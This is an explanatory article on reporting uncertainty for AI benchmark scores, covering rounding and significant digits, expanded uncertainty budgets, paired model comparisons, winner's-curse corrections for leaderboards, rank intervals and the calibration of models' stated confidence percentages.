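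The ban on intermediate rounding matters more. The worked budget for the score of 174 out of 198 had components of 2.3 and 1.7 percentage points. Combining those rounded figures gives U = 5.7, while the unrounded ones (2.3194 and 1.7321) give 5.8. That error is harmless, but larger ones are easy to make. Denker and Smith (2018), in *Guard Digits versus Roundoff Error versus Overall Uncertainty*, calculate the amount of gas in a bottle from its pressure, volume and temperature, all accurate to 1% or better. The full readings give 0.04855 mol. Rounding each reading first, as coarsely as some textbooks require, gives 0.050 mol, which is wrong by several standard deviations.

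### Why two digits are enough

An uncertainty is itself an estimate. If it is a standard deviation from n readings, its own relative uncertainty is roughly 1/√(2(n − 1)), and JCGM tabulates the exact values for normally distributed data:

| Readings | Uncertainty of the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 20 | 16% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 50 | 10% |

Suppose ten readings give a standard uncertainty of 2.3194. The right value could easily be 1.8 or 2.9, so the last three digits mean nothing. Knowing a standard deviation to within 1% would take about 5,000 readings.

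The sampling uncertainty of a benchmark score is better known than this, because it is calculated from p(1 − p) rather than from the spread of a few readings. For 174 out of 198 it was 2.3 points. The formula gives 2.1 points if the true accuracy is one standard uncertainty above the observed one and 2.5 if it is one below, so even here the second digit is uncertain. The allowance for prompts and settings is less certain still, since replacing one reasonable guess about its distribution with another changed U from 5.8 to 5.2.

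Keeping only one significant digit of an uncertainty can add a large rounding error. Rounding 1.4 to 1 reduces the uncertainty by 29%, and rounding 1.5 to 2 increases it by a third. Rounding to two significant digits never changes it by more than 5%.

Particle physicists use a compromise from the Particle Data Group (PDG), which compiles the field's measurements. STAR's *Significant digits for HepData table*, guidance for an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, quotes the rule. If the first three digits of the error lie between 100 and 354, physicists keep two digits, and if they lie between 355 and 949, they keep one. From 950 to 999, they round up to 1,000 and keep two. The rule is normally for standard uncertainties, and it would leave u_c = 2.9 unchanged. Applying it to U = 5.8 would give (88 ± 6)%, which is also a respectable way to report the score.

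Clymo (2019), in *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012 are worth reporting?*, complained that none of the usual rules of thumb seemed to be based on evidence, and worked out how much information each digit of a mean holds. The resulting rule, which is close to JCGM's, is to report the mean to the decimal place of the first or second non-zero digit of its standard error. For example, a mean of 34.63 with a standard error of 25.62 becomes 35 ± 26.

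The level of confidence should not be stated too precisely either. JCGM says it usually makes no sense to distinguish a 95% interval from one of 94% or 96%. GLP 9, however, mentions 95.45%, the figure for k = 2 with a perfect normal distribution. A report that repeated this figure would be stating its uncertainty with false precision.

### Applying the rule to AI scores

The rule can remove decimals or add them, depending on the size of the test. The last three rows here are for sampling uncertainty alone:

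| Right answers | Exact percentage | U before rounding (k = 2) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 of 198, with settings | 87.8788... | 5.790 | (87.9 ± 5.8)% |
| 45 of 60 | 75 | 11.180 | (75 ± 11)% |
| 1,855 of 2,500 | 74.2 | 1.750 | (74.2 ± 1.8)% |
| 17,612 of 20,000 | 88.06 | 0.459 | (88.06 ± 0.46)% |

When U is between 1 and 10 points, the score gets one decimal place. That covers most benchmarks with a few hundred to a few thousand questions. A second decimal place requires a U below 1 point, which a large test alone is not enough to achieve. For example, if the last score in the table had the same settings component as the first, it would be reported as (88.1 ± 3.5)%.

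The third row corresponds to a real score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 74.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines. The test has 2,500 questions, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a summary of how Anthropic ran it on an earlier model. If Anthropic used all of them and they are independent, sampling alone gives U = 1.8 points, and the decimal is defensible if U is reported with the score. Another Claude model graded the answers in the earlier evaluation. If that was also true here, the full U is larger, but the decimal would still be defensible unless U reached 10 points.

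Anthropic's table omits uncertainties, which is a worse fault than any of its decimals. Rounding 74.2% to 74% would change the score by 0.2 points, while the missing uncertainty is at least 1.8 points. Readers who have a score and its uncertainty can easily round the score themselves, but they can't work out the full uncertainty from a rounded score. Similarly, the developer who published 87.88% printed only one digit too many but left out an uncertainty of nearly 6 points.

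Other fields treat a missing uncertainty as a serious omission. EA (2022), the European association of accreditation bodies, considers a result complete only if it includes both a value and an uncertainty. PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) lists a missing uncertainty, but not excess digits, among the reasons for leaving a measurement out of the calculation of a particle's properties.

AI has no such custom. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calls machine learning notorious for handling uncertainty badly, and recommends that benchmarks report a confidence interval for each estimate. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line AI agents, deliberately omits intervals because its argument rests on large gaps between types of task, and it warns readers not to make much of tiny differences in rank. That is a fair defence for the large gaps, and the warning is better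 than nothing, but without intervals readers can't tell which differences are too small to trust.

### The smallest step a score can take

The number of questions on a test limits how finely it can measure. With 198 questions, the score from one run moves in steps of 0.51 points. A reader who knows the number of questions can tell from "87.9%" that the model got 174 right, so a second decimal adds no information. For tests of up to 1,000 questions, one decimal is always enough to identify the number of correct answers.

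JCGM treats the step between values on a digital display as a source of uncertainty. The true value is equally likely to lie anywhere within half a step of the reading, so the standard uncertainty is the step divided by √12, or 0.29 of a step. This component is often negligible. In JCGM's draft example on measuring acidity, it is about a hundredth of the other uncertainty in the voltage readings.

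A benchmark score needs no separate uncertainty term for its 0.51-point step, because the sampling formula already treats the score as a count. Finer steps don't justify more digits either. Averaging five runs reduces the step to 0.10 points, but in the earlier example it reduced the standard uncertainty of generalized accuracy only from 2.3 points to 2.1.

The step is also much smaller than any difference that would be statistically significant. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates that, even in the best case, an exact test at the usual 5% level cannot distinguish two models that differ by fewer than six questions, which is 3.0 points here.

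### Using digits to signal uncertainty

Many people learn at school to show uncertainty through the number of digits. Under the usual convention for significant figures, the error is at most about half a unit in the last digit, so "87.9%" means between 87.85% and 87.95%.

This convention is nearly useless for AI scores because each digit changes the implied uncertainty by a factor of ten, and real uncertainties usually fall in between. Reporting "88%" implies ± 0.5 points, about a twelfth of the U of 5.8. Rounding to "90%" implies ± 5, which is about right, but it moves the score by 2 points and leaves readers unsure whether the zero is significant. A developer would need about 17,000 independent questions to reduce U to the 0.5 points that "88%" implies, and 1.7 million to justify one decimal place.

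In practice, the number of digits often reflects habit. *How much precision in reporting statistics is enough?* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2015) points out that statistical software prints a preset number of decimals regardless of how accurate the data are. On one cybersecurity test, Anthropic reports 76.3% for its own Claude Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. By the convention that the last digit indicates the precision, OpenAI's score would be ten times as uncertain, but the two scores were more likely just formatted differently.

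In *Uncertainty as Applied to Measurements and Calculations*, the physicist John Denker (2003) argues for abolishing significant figures because they make one numeral express both a value and its uncertainty. He objects that they state the uncertainty crudely and erratically, and that the rounding degrades the value. Denker would write both numbers out, as in 1.234 ± 0.055, with enough digits to avoid losing information but few enough to be convenient. He advises readers to infer nothing from the number of digits unless they are sure the writer intended it.

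Denker and Smith illustrate the damage with a tank whose circumference is 3,000 ± 3 inches. Dividing by 2π gives a radius of 477.46 ± 0.48 inches. Rounding to significant figures would give 477 inches, which shifts the answer by almost the whole uncertainty. To prevent this, they recommend keeping at least one extra "guard digit". JCGM's rule usually keeps one too. In (87.9 ± 5.8)%, the 7 is doubtful and the 9 is a guard digit.

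The two approaches differ on whether extra digits do harm. Denker and Smith say there is never a penalty for them. That is reasonable advice for students and for colleagues who can see the uncertainty, but it is wrong for the general public, because people in the experiments described earlier often gave more weight to numbers with more digits.

### When there is room for only one number

The case for rounding is strong where an uncertainty may not fit, such as in a headline or a sentence in a speech. In *Too many digits*, Cole (2015), a statistical reviewer for medical journals, warns that excess digits swamp readers and obscure the message, and cites an editors' rule of thumb of two or three effective digits.

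Rounding also adds very little uncertainty. Reporting a score to the nearest whole percentage point adds a standard uncertainty of 0.29 points, which, combined with the existing 2.9 points, leaves U at 5.8. A headline can therefore say "88%" with no real loss, or "nearly 90%", which also makes clear that the figure is approximate. Neither version shows how uncertain the score is, so the article or announcement beneath the headline should state the uncertainty.

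Some percentages should be reported with decimals. *Missing the point* found that only around half of the percentages it examined in journals followed the guidelines on decimal places. The most common fault was too many decimals, but according to the paper, too much rounding can also make differences look too small. For example, a model that gets 2,490 of 2,500 questions right scores 99.6%, and rounding this to 100% would hide its ten mistakes. Reporting the errors (0.4%, or 10 in 2,500) avoids the problem.

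Rounding can shrink or widen small gaps between scores. Models with 175 and 174 right answers out of 198 both score 88% to the nearest whole number, while one with 173 scores 87%. Each gap is a single question, but rounding removes the first and roughly doubles the second. Anyone reporting a comparison of two scores in a headline should therefore calculate the difference before rounding.

### Averages and data for others to use

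An average over several benchmarks follows the same procedure. If the errors are uncorrelated, the earlier formula for u_c applies, with each benchmark's weight as its sensitivity coefficient. Suppose a model gets 174 of 198, 1,855 of 2,500 and 312 of 500 questions right on three benchmarks. The scores are 87.88%, 74.2% and 62.4%, with sampling uncertainties of 2.32, 0.88 and 2.17 points. With equal weights of one third, a spreadsheet gives an average of 74.8263%. The formula gives u = 1.10 points, so the result is (74.8 ± 2.2)%.

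If every question had equal weight instead, the result would be (73.2 ± 1.6)%, so the weights belong in the report too.

Averaging reduces independent errors, which tempts people to report averages with more decimals. But it would take 22 benchmarks as uncertain as the 198-question one to bring U below 1 point and justify a second decimal. That number assumes the errors are independent, which they may not be if one grader scores every benchmark.

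Data meant for reanalysis should instead keep their extra digits. Denker and Smith advise assuming that someone will use one's results as an input, and note that an unreliable digit is more informative than a missing one. An early post by Denker, *sig digs versus signals extracted from noise*, defends recording raw data such as 0.048 ± 0.018 to three decimals even though the second is already doubtful. Averaging many such readings can reveal a signal much smaller than the noise in any one of them, but not if rounding has already removed it.

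Suppose an evaluator reruns a 198-question benchmark every month to see whether a model has changed. If the model's typical score drops from 175 correct answers to 174, it will still round to 88%. The counts will show the drop, and many months of them may reveal whether it is more than noise. It is therefore better to record raw benchmark data as counts than as percentages, and better still to record the result for each question. A count such as 174/198 is exact and takes no more room than a percentage with four decimals.

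### The full statement of a score

When a report gives an expanded uncertainty U, JCGM asks for a full description of the measurand, the result as y ± U with its units, the coverage factor k, and the approximate level of confidence and how it was determined. ILAC likewise requires calibration certificates to state the coverage factor and coverage probability, with a short explanatory note.

JCGM prefers to reserve the ± sign for expanded uncertainties, because readers tend to read it as a high-confidence interval. A standard uncertainty can go in parentheses, as in 87.9(2.9)%. The ± sign also implies a symmetrical interval, so for a perfect score on 15 questions it is better to give the ends of the interval, 80% and 100%.

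The measurand has to match the budget. The U of 5.8 includes an allowance for different prompts and settings, so the statement must not limit the result to the one prompt that the developer used. For a fictional Model X tested on GPQA-Diamond, the full statement could read:

> Model X's expected accuracy on difficult science questions like those in GPQA-Diamond, with any commonly used prompt and temperature, is (87.9 ± 5.8)%. The estimate comes from one run on 10 November 2026, in which the model correctly answered 174 of the benchmark's 198 questions. The figure after the ± sign is the expanded uncertainty U = k u_c, where u_c = 2.9 percentage points and k = 2, giving about 95% coverage if the distribution is nearly normal. The standard uncertainty u_c combines two components, treated as uncorrelated: 2.3 points for the sampling of questions and answers (Type A, from the number of right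 answers) and 1.7 points for the prompt and settings (Type B, from a flat distribution with limits of ± 3 points, based on tests of another model). The second component may include some of the randomness already in the first, so U may be slightly too large. U does not cover mistakes in the answer key or later changes to the model. Only the final figures are rounded, each to the nearest digit. The accompanying files contain the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the scoring script and the model's answer to every question.

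## Judging whether one model beats another

Suppose the first model answers 174 of the benchmark's 198 questions correctly and a second model answers 168. Their scores are 87.9% and 84.8%, a gap of six questions, or 3.0 percentage points. Does this gap show that the first model is better?

The common test of whether error bars overlap is too strict. With uncertainty from sampling alone, the two scores are (87.9 ± 4.6)% and (84.8 ± 5.1)%, so their error bars overlap. They would stop overlapping only if the gap exceeded 4.6 + 5.1 = 9.7 points, about twice the gap needed as evidence that one model is better. Separate error bars ignore the fact that both models answered the same questions.

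### Pairing the answers

The calculation needs to know which questions each model got right:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 160 | 14 | 174 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 168 | 30 | 198 |

The 176 questions on which both succeeded or both failed don't favour either model. Score each question +1 if only the first model got it right, −1 if only the second did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 6/198, or 3.0 points, and the variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

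22/198 − (6/198)² = 0.110

The standard uncertainty of the difference is therefore √(0.110/198), or 2.4 points, and with k = 2 the difference is 3.0 ± 4.7 points. The interval runs from −1.7 to 7.7 points, which includes zero, so it doesn't support a ranking.

If the models had taken different sets of questions, their uncertainties would combine as √(2.3² + 2.5²) and U would be 6.9 points. Pairing gives a smaller figure because models tend to find the same questions hard, and that shared luck cancels in the subtraction. With r as the correlation between the two models' results, the earlier formula for correlated errors becomes

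u² = u_A² + u_B² − 2 r u_A u_B

Here the correlation, r, is 0.53. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its standard error and this correlation whenever a report compares models. When questions come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences as it does to the scores.

The total scores alone can't establish whether one model beats the other. If the first model had correctly answered six questions that the second missed, and the second had answered none that the first missed, both scores and their error bars would be unchanged, but the difference would be 3.0 ± 2.4 points.

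McNemar's test uses the same information. If the models were equally good, each of the 22 disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8, in either direction, would then be 29%, far above the usual 5% threshold. A split of 16 to 6 would just miss the threshold (p = 0.052), and 17 to 5 would meet it. The test is exact even with few disagreements, so it is the safer choice in such cases.

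Outsiders need the result for each question to do any of this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that compares models using decades-old statistical methods, takes a table of results for each question as input instead of a pair of scores. For cases where only the scores are available, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: the paired uncertainty of a difference is roughly the ordinary uncertainty of one score. In this example, the two are 2.4 and 2.3 points. Wang derived the rule from tests marked right or wrong and did not adjust for grouped questions.

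Wang shows that a leaderboard can't, in general, give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison. Two versions of one model may agree on nearly every question, so a small gap between their scores is informative, while the same gap between either version and an unrelated model may be uninformative.

### How many questions a comparison needs

A test that finds no difference may simply be too small. Its statistical power is the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

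n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the question-by-question differences and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the models disagree on one question in nine, as these two do, v is about 0.11:

| True gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 350 |
| 3 points | 970 |
| 2 points | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 8,700 |

With 198 questions, a true gap of 3 points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time, when chance raised the observed gap to 4.6 points or more. Small tests that do find a significant difference therefore usually exaggerate the winner's lead. Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that many standard language tests were too small to reliably detect improvements of the size researchers claimed on them (cited in *evalci*).

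Running each question several times helps more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the variation in question difficulty but none of the models' own randomness, so randomness makes up a larger share of the remaining variance. Wang found that it was usually the larger part at ordinary temperatures. If randomness accounts for 26% of the variance of a single answer, as in the median LeetCode case, five runs per model would cut U for the difference by a quarter, from 4.7 points to 3.5, but would cut U for the first model's own score by only about a tenth.

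Wang uses HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, as an example. If two models each solve about half the questions, the gap between their scores must be at least 11 points to be significant when the scores are treated as independent, or 8 points when they are paired question by question. Combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowers the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

### Stating a difference that is too small to call

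In summer 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead on the platform's scoring scale. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the gap with a p-value of 0.935 and says the sample is not enough to confirm that the professionals were really ahead.

A reader can also recover the uncertainty from the p-value. If the average is roughly normally distributed, a p-value of 0.935 corresponds to a gap of 0.08 standard uncertainties, so u is about 3.2 points and the result is 0.3 ± 6.4. People may reasonably call that a tie if they mean that they can't tell from the data which team was better. The result doesn't show that the teams were equal, because a true gap of 5 points in either direction would also fit the data.

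The interval does rule out a repeat of 2024 and early 2025, when the professionals led by between 8.9 and 20 points. The headline, "Pros Beat Bots", is less careful than Wilson's analysis, which is also careful about the trend. The gap had been 1.25 points in spring, but instead of reporting that the bots were closing in, Wilson tests the change and finds it far from significant (p = 0.784).

### The top score is probably too high

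The comparisons so far assume that the two models were chosen before anyone saw their scores. A leaderboard instead singles out the model that scored highest, which is probably good but probably also lucky. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 85% and take the 198-question test. Each score has a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, and the correlation between models is 0.53 as before. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.7 points too high, an error nearly as large as the lead in the first example.

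Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate this bias from a leaderboard's own results. For SWE-bench Verified, with its 500 programming tasks, the method works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, with replacement, and keep every model's result on each task drawn.
2. Rank the models on those tasks alone.
3. Take the winner and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
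4. Repeat 5,000 times and average.
5. Multiply by √(268/500), because smaller samples exaggerate the bias.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but it handles near-ties badly because it treats small gaps in the observed scores as real. With fewer tasks per draw, chance variation is much larger than those gaps, so closely matched models change places as equally good models would.

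In a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries, two systems shared the lead at 79.2%. The correction takes off 0.9 points, which is more than seven of the 13 increases in this leaderboard's top score in 2025. In Xu and colleagues' draws, the joint leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the system in third place came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in the top tier, meaning that all 13 share at least one plausible rank.

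They applied the method to 14 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| LiveBench, pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

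Correcting for bias in the first-place score changed it by more than 1 point on seven benchmarks, and 12 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The bias is largest when there are few tasks and many close competitors. Halving it requires about four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, picked the winner on one half and rescored it on the other. The correction cut the average overstatement of the winner's score from 2.4 points to 0.7. In simulations with known true scores, it cut the average bias from 1.4 points to 0.2. The typical error of a winner's score fell only from 2.0 points to 1.6, because the correction can estimate how lucky winners usually are but not how lucky a particular winner was.

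The correction is itself uncertain. Robustness checks on SWE-bench Verified gave between 1.12 and 1.20 points instead of 0.90, so it is fair to report "about 1 point" but not to give a second decimal. The size of the top tier also depends on the chosen rank intervals, with 13 systems if the intervals hold 80% of the draws and 24 if they hold 95%. The method doesn't account for randomness in the models' answers or any advantage from having seen the tasks in training.

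### Intervals for ranks

A rank needs an interval as much as a score does, and paired tests can provide one. Suppose there are 20 models, and tests find that four are significantly better than Model X and nine are significantly worse. Model X's rank is then somewhere from fifth to eleventh.

If 45 models were equally good, comparing one of them with the other 44 at a 5% error rate would still produce about two false winners by chance. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, address this with Holm's correction. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with the permitted error rate divided by the number of tests, the next with the rate divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value is too large. A 95% interval allots half of the 5% to each end, so with 44 comparisons the smallest p-value has to be below 0.025/44, or about 0.0006.

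In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rank about 98% of the time, even when some models were exactly tied. Intervals from an ordinary bootstrap did equally well without ties, but with ties they contained the true rank only 66% of the time. Xu and colleagues use smaller draws to avoid this problem.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the method to public data from Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first among 45 models. The next two could each have ranked anywhere from second to seventh, and the four after them anywhere from second to eighth. OpenAI's o3, listed second, had a rating of 1082.69 with an interval of about ± 6.5, so the last decimal is meaningless, and even the whole-number part doesn't separate o3 from its neighbours.

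Whether one model beats another also depends on what one wants to generalize to. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. If one treats all 570,000 answers per model as separate observations, every model gets a definite rank, which supports a claim about this exact set of questions and prompts. If one treats the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the same scores have wider intervals, some of which overlap, and three models could each be fourth.

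With 570,000 answers, even a trivial gap between two models is statistically significant, so a clear difference in rank can still be unimportant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether the gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice, such as 2 points, rather than whether it exceeds zero.

### How often close ranks fail to show a winner

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined whether several public leaderboards show that one AI agent beats another. An agent counted as the winner of a pair only if it led by at least 2 points and the 95% interval for its lead excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, five had a clear winner, 39 did not, and the result for one depended on how the tasks were weighted. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a winner.

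Part of this comes from Huang's scoring, which gave each of the benchmark's 12 code repositories equal weight. Some repositories supply far more tasks than others, so a few tasks from a small one can move the score a lot. One of the joint leaders scored 76.8%, with an interval of 69.0% to 83.3%, about twice as wide as the simple formula gives for 500 equally weighted tasks. Equal repository weights are reasonable if one cares about performance on a new repository, but they make it harder to identify a winner. However, Xu and colleagues weighted every task equally and also couldn't separate the leaders.

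Results varied on other leaderboards. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, none of the six pairs among four comparable systems had a winner. On DataAgentBench, 10 of 28 pairs were unresolved. On the Open Agent leaderboard, all 66 comparisons among the top 12 configurations held up. However, that leaderboard publishes only aggregate results, so Huang could check whether the order was stable across benchmarks but not how uncertain each score was.

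Huang calls the unresolved pairs "underpowered", which is slightly misleading because the label also covers pairs whose gap is below 2 points. More data might only confirm that those agents are practically equal.

### Looking again as results come in

Leaderboards change as evaluators add runs, and people check them repeatedly. If two models are equally good, a single planned significance test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of producing a false winner. If someone runs the test after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 19%.

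One solution is a test based on betting. Start with $1 and repeatedly bet that the first model will win the next disagreement. If it is no better than the second, these bets are fair at best, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. One can therefore check the balance as often as one likes and declare a winner if it reaches $20. In the example with 14 wins and 8 losses, betting 30% of the balance each time gives

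1.3¹⁴ × 0.7⁸ = 2.3

That profit is far too small. A test that lets you check the results at any time usually needs more data than one with a single planned check.

Statisticians call the running balance an e-process. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to repeated runs of a fixed benchmark. Betting question by question can go wrong in this setting because two models with equal overall accuracy may each be reliably better on certain questions. The method instead divides the benchmark into blocks, such as whole conversations, and bets on each block in proportion to its share of the questions. It then uses a version of Holm's correction to account for comparing all pairs of models.

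One study ran ten open models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nine single-run rankings differed from the ranking over all 20 runs, always because three closely matched models had changed places. The study's method established a winner in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, but still could not separate those three models after 20. In simulations, repeating paired t-tests with the ordinary Holm correction after each run produced false winners more often than the intended 5% of the time.

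These results show which model is more accurate on the GSM8K questions, but not which would be more accurate on new ones. The guarantee also requires fixing the list of models in advance or choosing it with separate data. It still holds when the same models are run more times, but not for a leaderboard that adds a new model every week.

### When many small leads add up

Developers can fairly object that these requirements are too strict, because small leads on nearly every benchmark are some evidence that a model is better, even if no single lead is significant.

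Small leads on several benchmarks are often convincing together even when none is convincing alone. Suppose the first model leads the second by 3.0 points on each of ten benchmarks, and each lead has a standard uncertainty of 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the average lead has a standard uncertainty of 2.4/√10, or about 0.76 points, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 3.0 ± 1.5 points. Two equally good models would produce ten leads in the same direction about once in 500 such comparisons.

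The argument fails if the benchmarks share an error that averaging can't reduce, such as an automated grader's bias towards one model's style on all ten. Overlapping questions cause a similar problem. The argument also fails if someone chose the benchmarks or the rival after seeing the results. A developer who runs 30 benchmarks and publishes the ten best can show a consistent lead for almost any model.

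Counting how many tests each model wins is a poor way to compare them, because it gives a small test the same weight as a large one. In Miller's example, an invented model called Galleon leads another, Dreadnought, by 2.5 points on a maths test with 5,000 questions, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 and 2.7 points on two smaller tests. Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, but only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. An average that weights each test by its precision puts Galleon ahead by 1.3 ± 1.2 points, while equal weights put Dreadnought ahead by 1.1 ± 1.9. Evaluators therefore have to choose weights that suit the purpose of the comparison, and do so before seeing the scores.

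An evaluator can judge whether a model would also lead on other benchmarks of the same kind by treating its lead on each benchmark as a single reading. The standard uncertainty of the average lead is then the standard deviation of the leads divided by √n, where n is the number of benchmarks. For ten benchmarks, the evaluator multiplies this by k = 2.3, because ten readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the ten leads average 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 5, the result is 3.0 ± 3.6, and the lead may not hold on other benchmarks. If the leads vary no more than sampling would explain, the result is 3.0 ± 1.7.

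A model's rank can stay consistent across datasets or change with the task. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 44 prediction methods on 51 datasets and found that every version of one simple method, k-nearest neighbours, ranked consistently at the bottom, so it would probably do badly on a new dataset too. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 language models for use in German public administration and found that different models came top on different tasks.

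## Checking the confidence percentages that models give

Models can attach a confidence percentage to their own answers. For example, when a user asks for the capital of Australia and how sure the model is, the model may output "Canberra, 95% confident". Researchers call this verbalized confidence. Evaluators can test these percentages by checking whether, for instance, about 95% of the answers that a model marks as 95% are right. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence.

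### How a model comes to write "95%"

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model produces confidence percentages in the same way. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes how, after the text "Confidence:", the model has a probability for each number on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose "95" has a probability of 50%, "90" has 30% and "85" has 20%. The user will see one of those three numbers, not their weighted average of 91.5.

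The confidence percentages that models give partly reflect which numbers are common in their training text. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, counted percentages in several kinds of writing. They found that 100% was extremely common in newspaper articles, often in quotes from people expressing absolute certainty, and that 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

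The stated number isn't arbitrary, though. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a confidence signal inside Google's Gemma 3 27B that forms just after the model finishes its answer and before it states its confidence. When they replaced the activity at that position with activity from a question on which the model was less confident, its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The activity there explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

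The written percentage loses some of this signal. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared an open model's written confidence in its answers to maths problems with the average over its digit probabilities, like the 91.5 above. The written number was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 64% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 77% for the average and the 50% expected from guessing.

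The internal signal can also be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), internal activity just before the answer predicted stated confidence fairly well but ranked right answers above wrong ones only 59% of the time. Reporting more digits would not make that signal a good estimate of whether an answer is right.

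### A scale of 101 values, mostly unused

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for an answer and a whole-number confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU (1,000 general knowledge questions), GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Model | Most common confidence | Its share of answers | Share of the top three values | Different values used | Right when stating the most common value |
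|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on two-thirds of the questions, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Every model's accuracy was lower than the confidence percentage it gave most often.

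The figures in the last column may be unreliable. For all six models, the share of right answers falls by exactly four points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly four more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, and real data are rarely so regular. GPT-5.2's reported accuracy of 78% on GSM8K is also surprisingly low, since leading models have long solved nearly all of those problems.

The evidence for clustering is stronger, because other researchers have found it too. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) reports that confidence percentages from GPT-4.1-mini and a Llama model clustered around values such as 85%, 90% and 95%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three open models, fewer than 5% of the stated values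 were below 50%.

### Why a coarser scale did slightly better

Dai and Wang then repeated the test with scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50. They compared the scales using metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from psychology. Its numerator measures how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Its denominator measures how well they do the task itself, which keeps an easy test from inflating the ratio. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and 0 means it is unrelated to whether the answers are right.

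Across seven models (the six above and an older Llama), the ratio averaged 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.77 on 0–10, 0.82 on 0–20, 0.77 on 0–50 and 0.76 on 0–100. All seven models did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, and each improvement was statistically significant, although the 95% intervals for the two averages overlap slightly. GPT-5.2 improved only from 0.92 to 0.95.

One unit on the 0–20 scale equals five percentage points, roughly the step models already use. Answers were also more varied on the coarser scale. Measured by entropy, a measure of spread, GPT-5.2's confidence figures on MMLU were as varied as if it had chosen among about three equally likely values on the 0–100 scale and about seven on the 0–20 scale.

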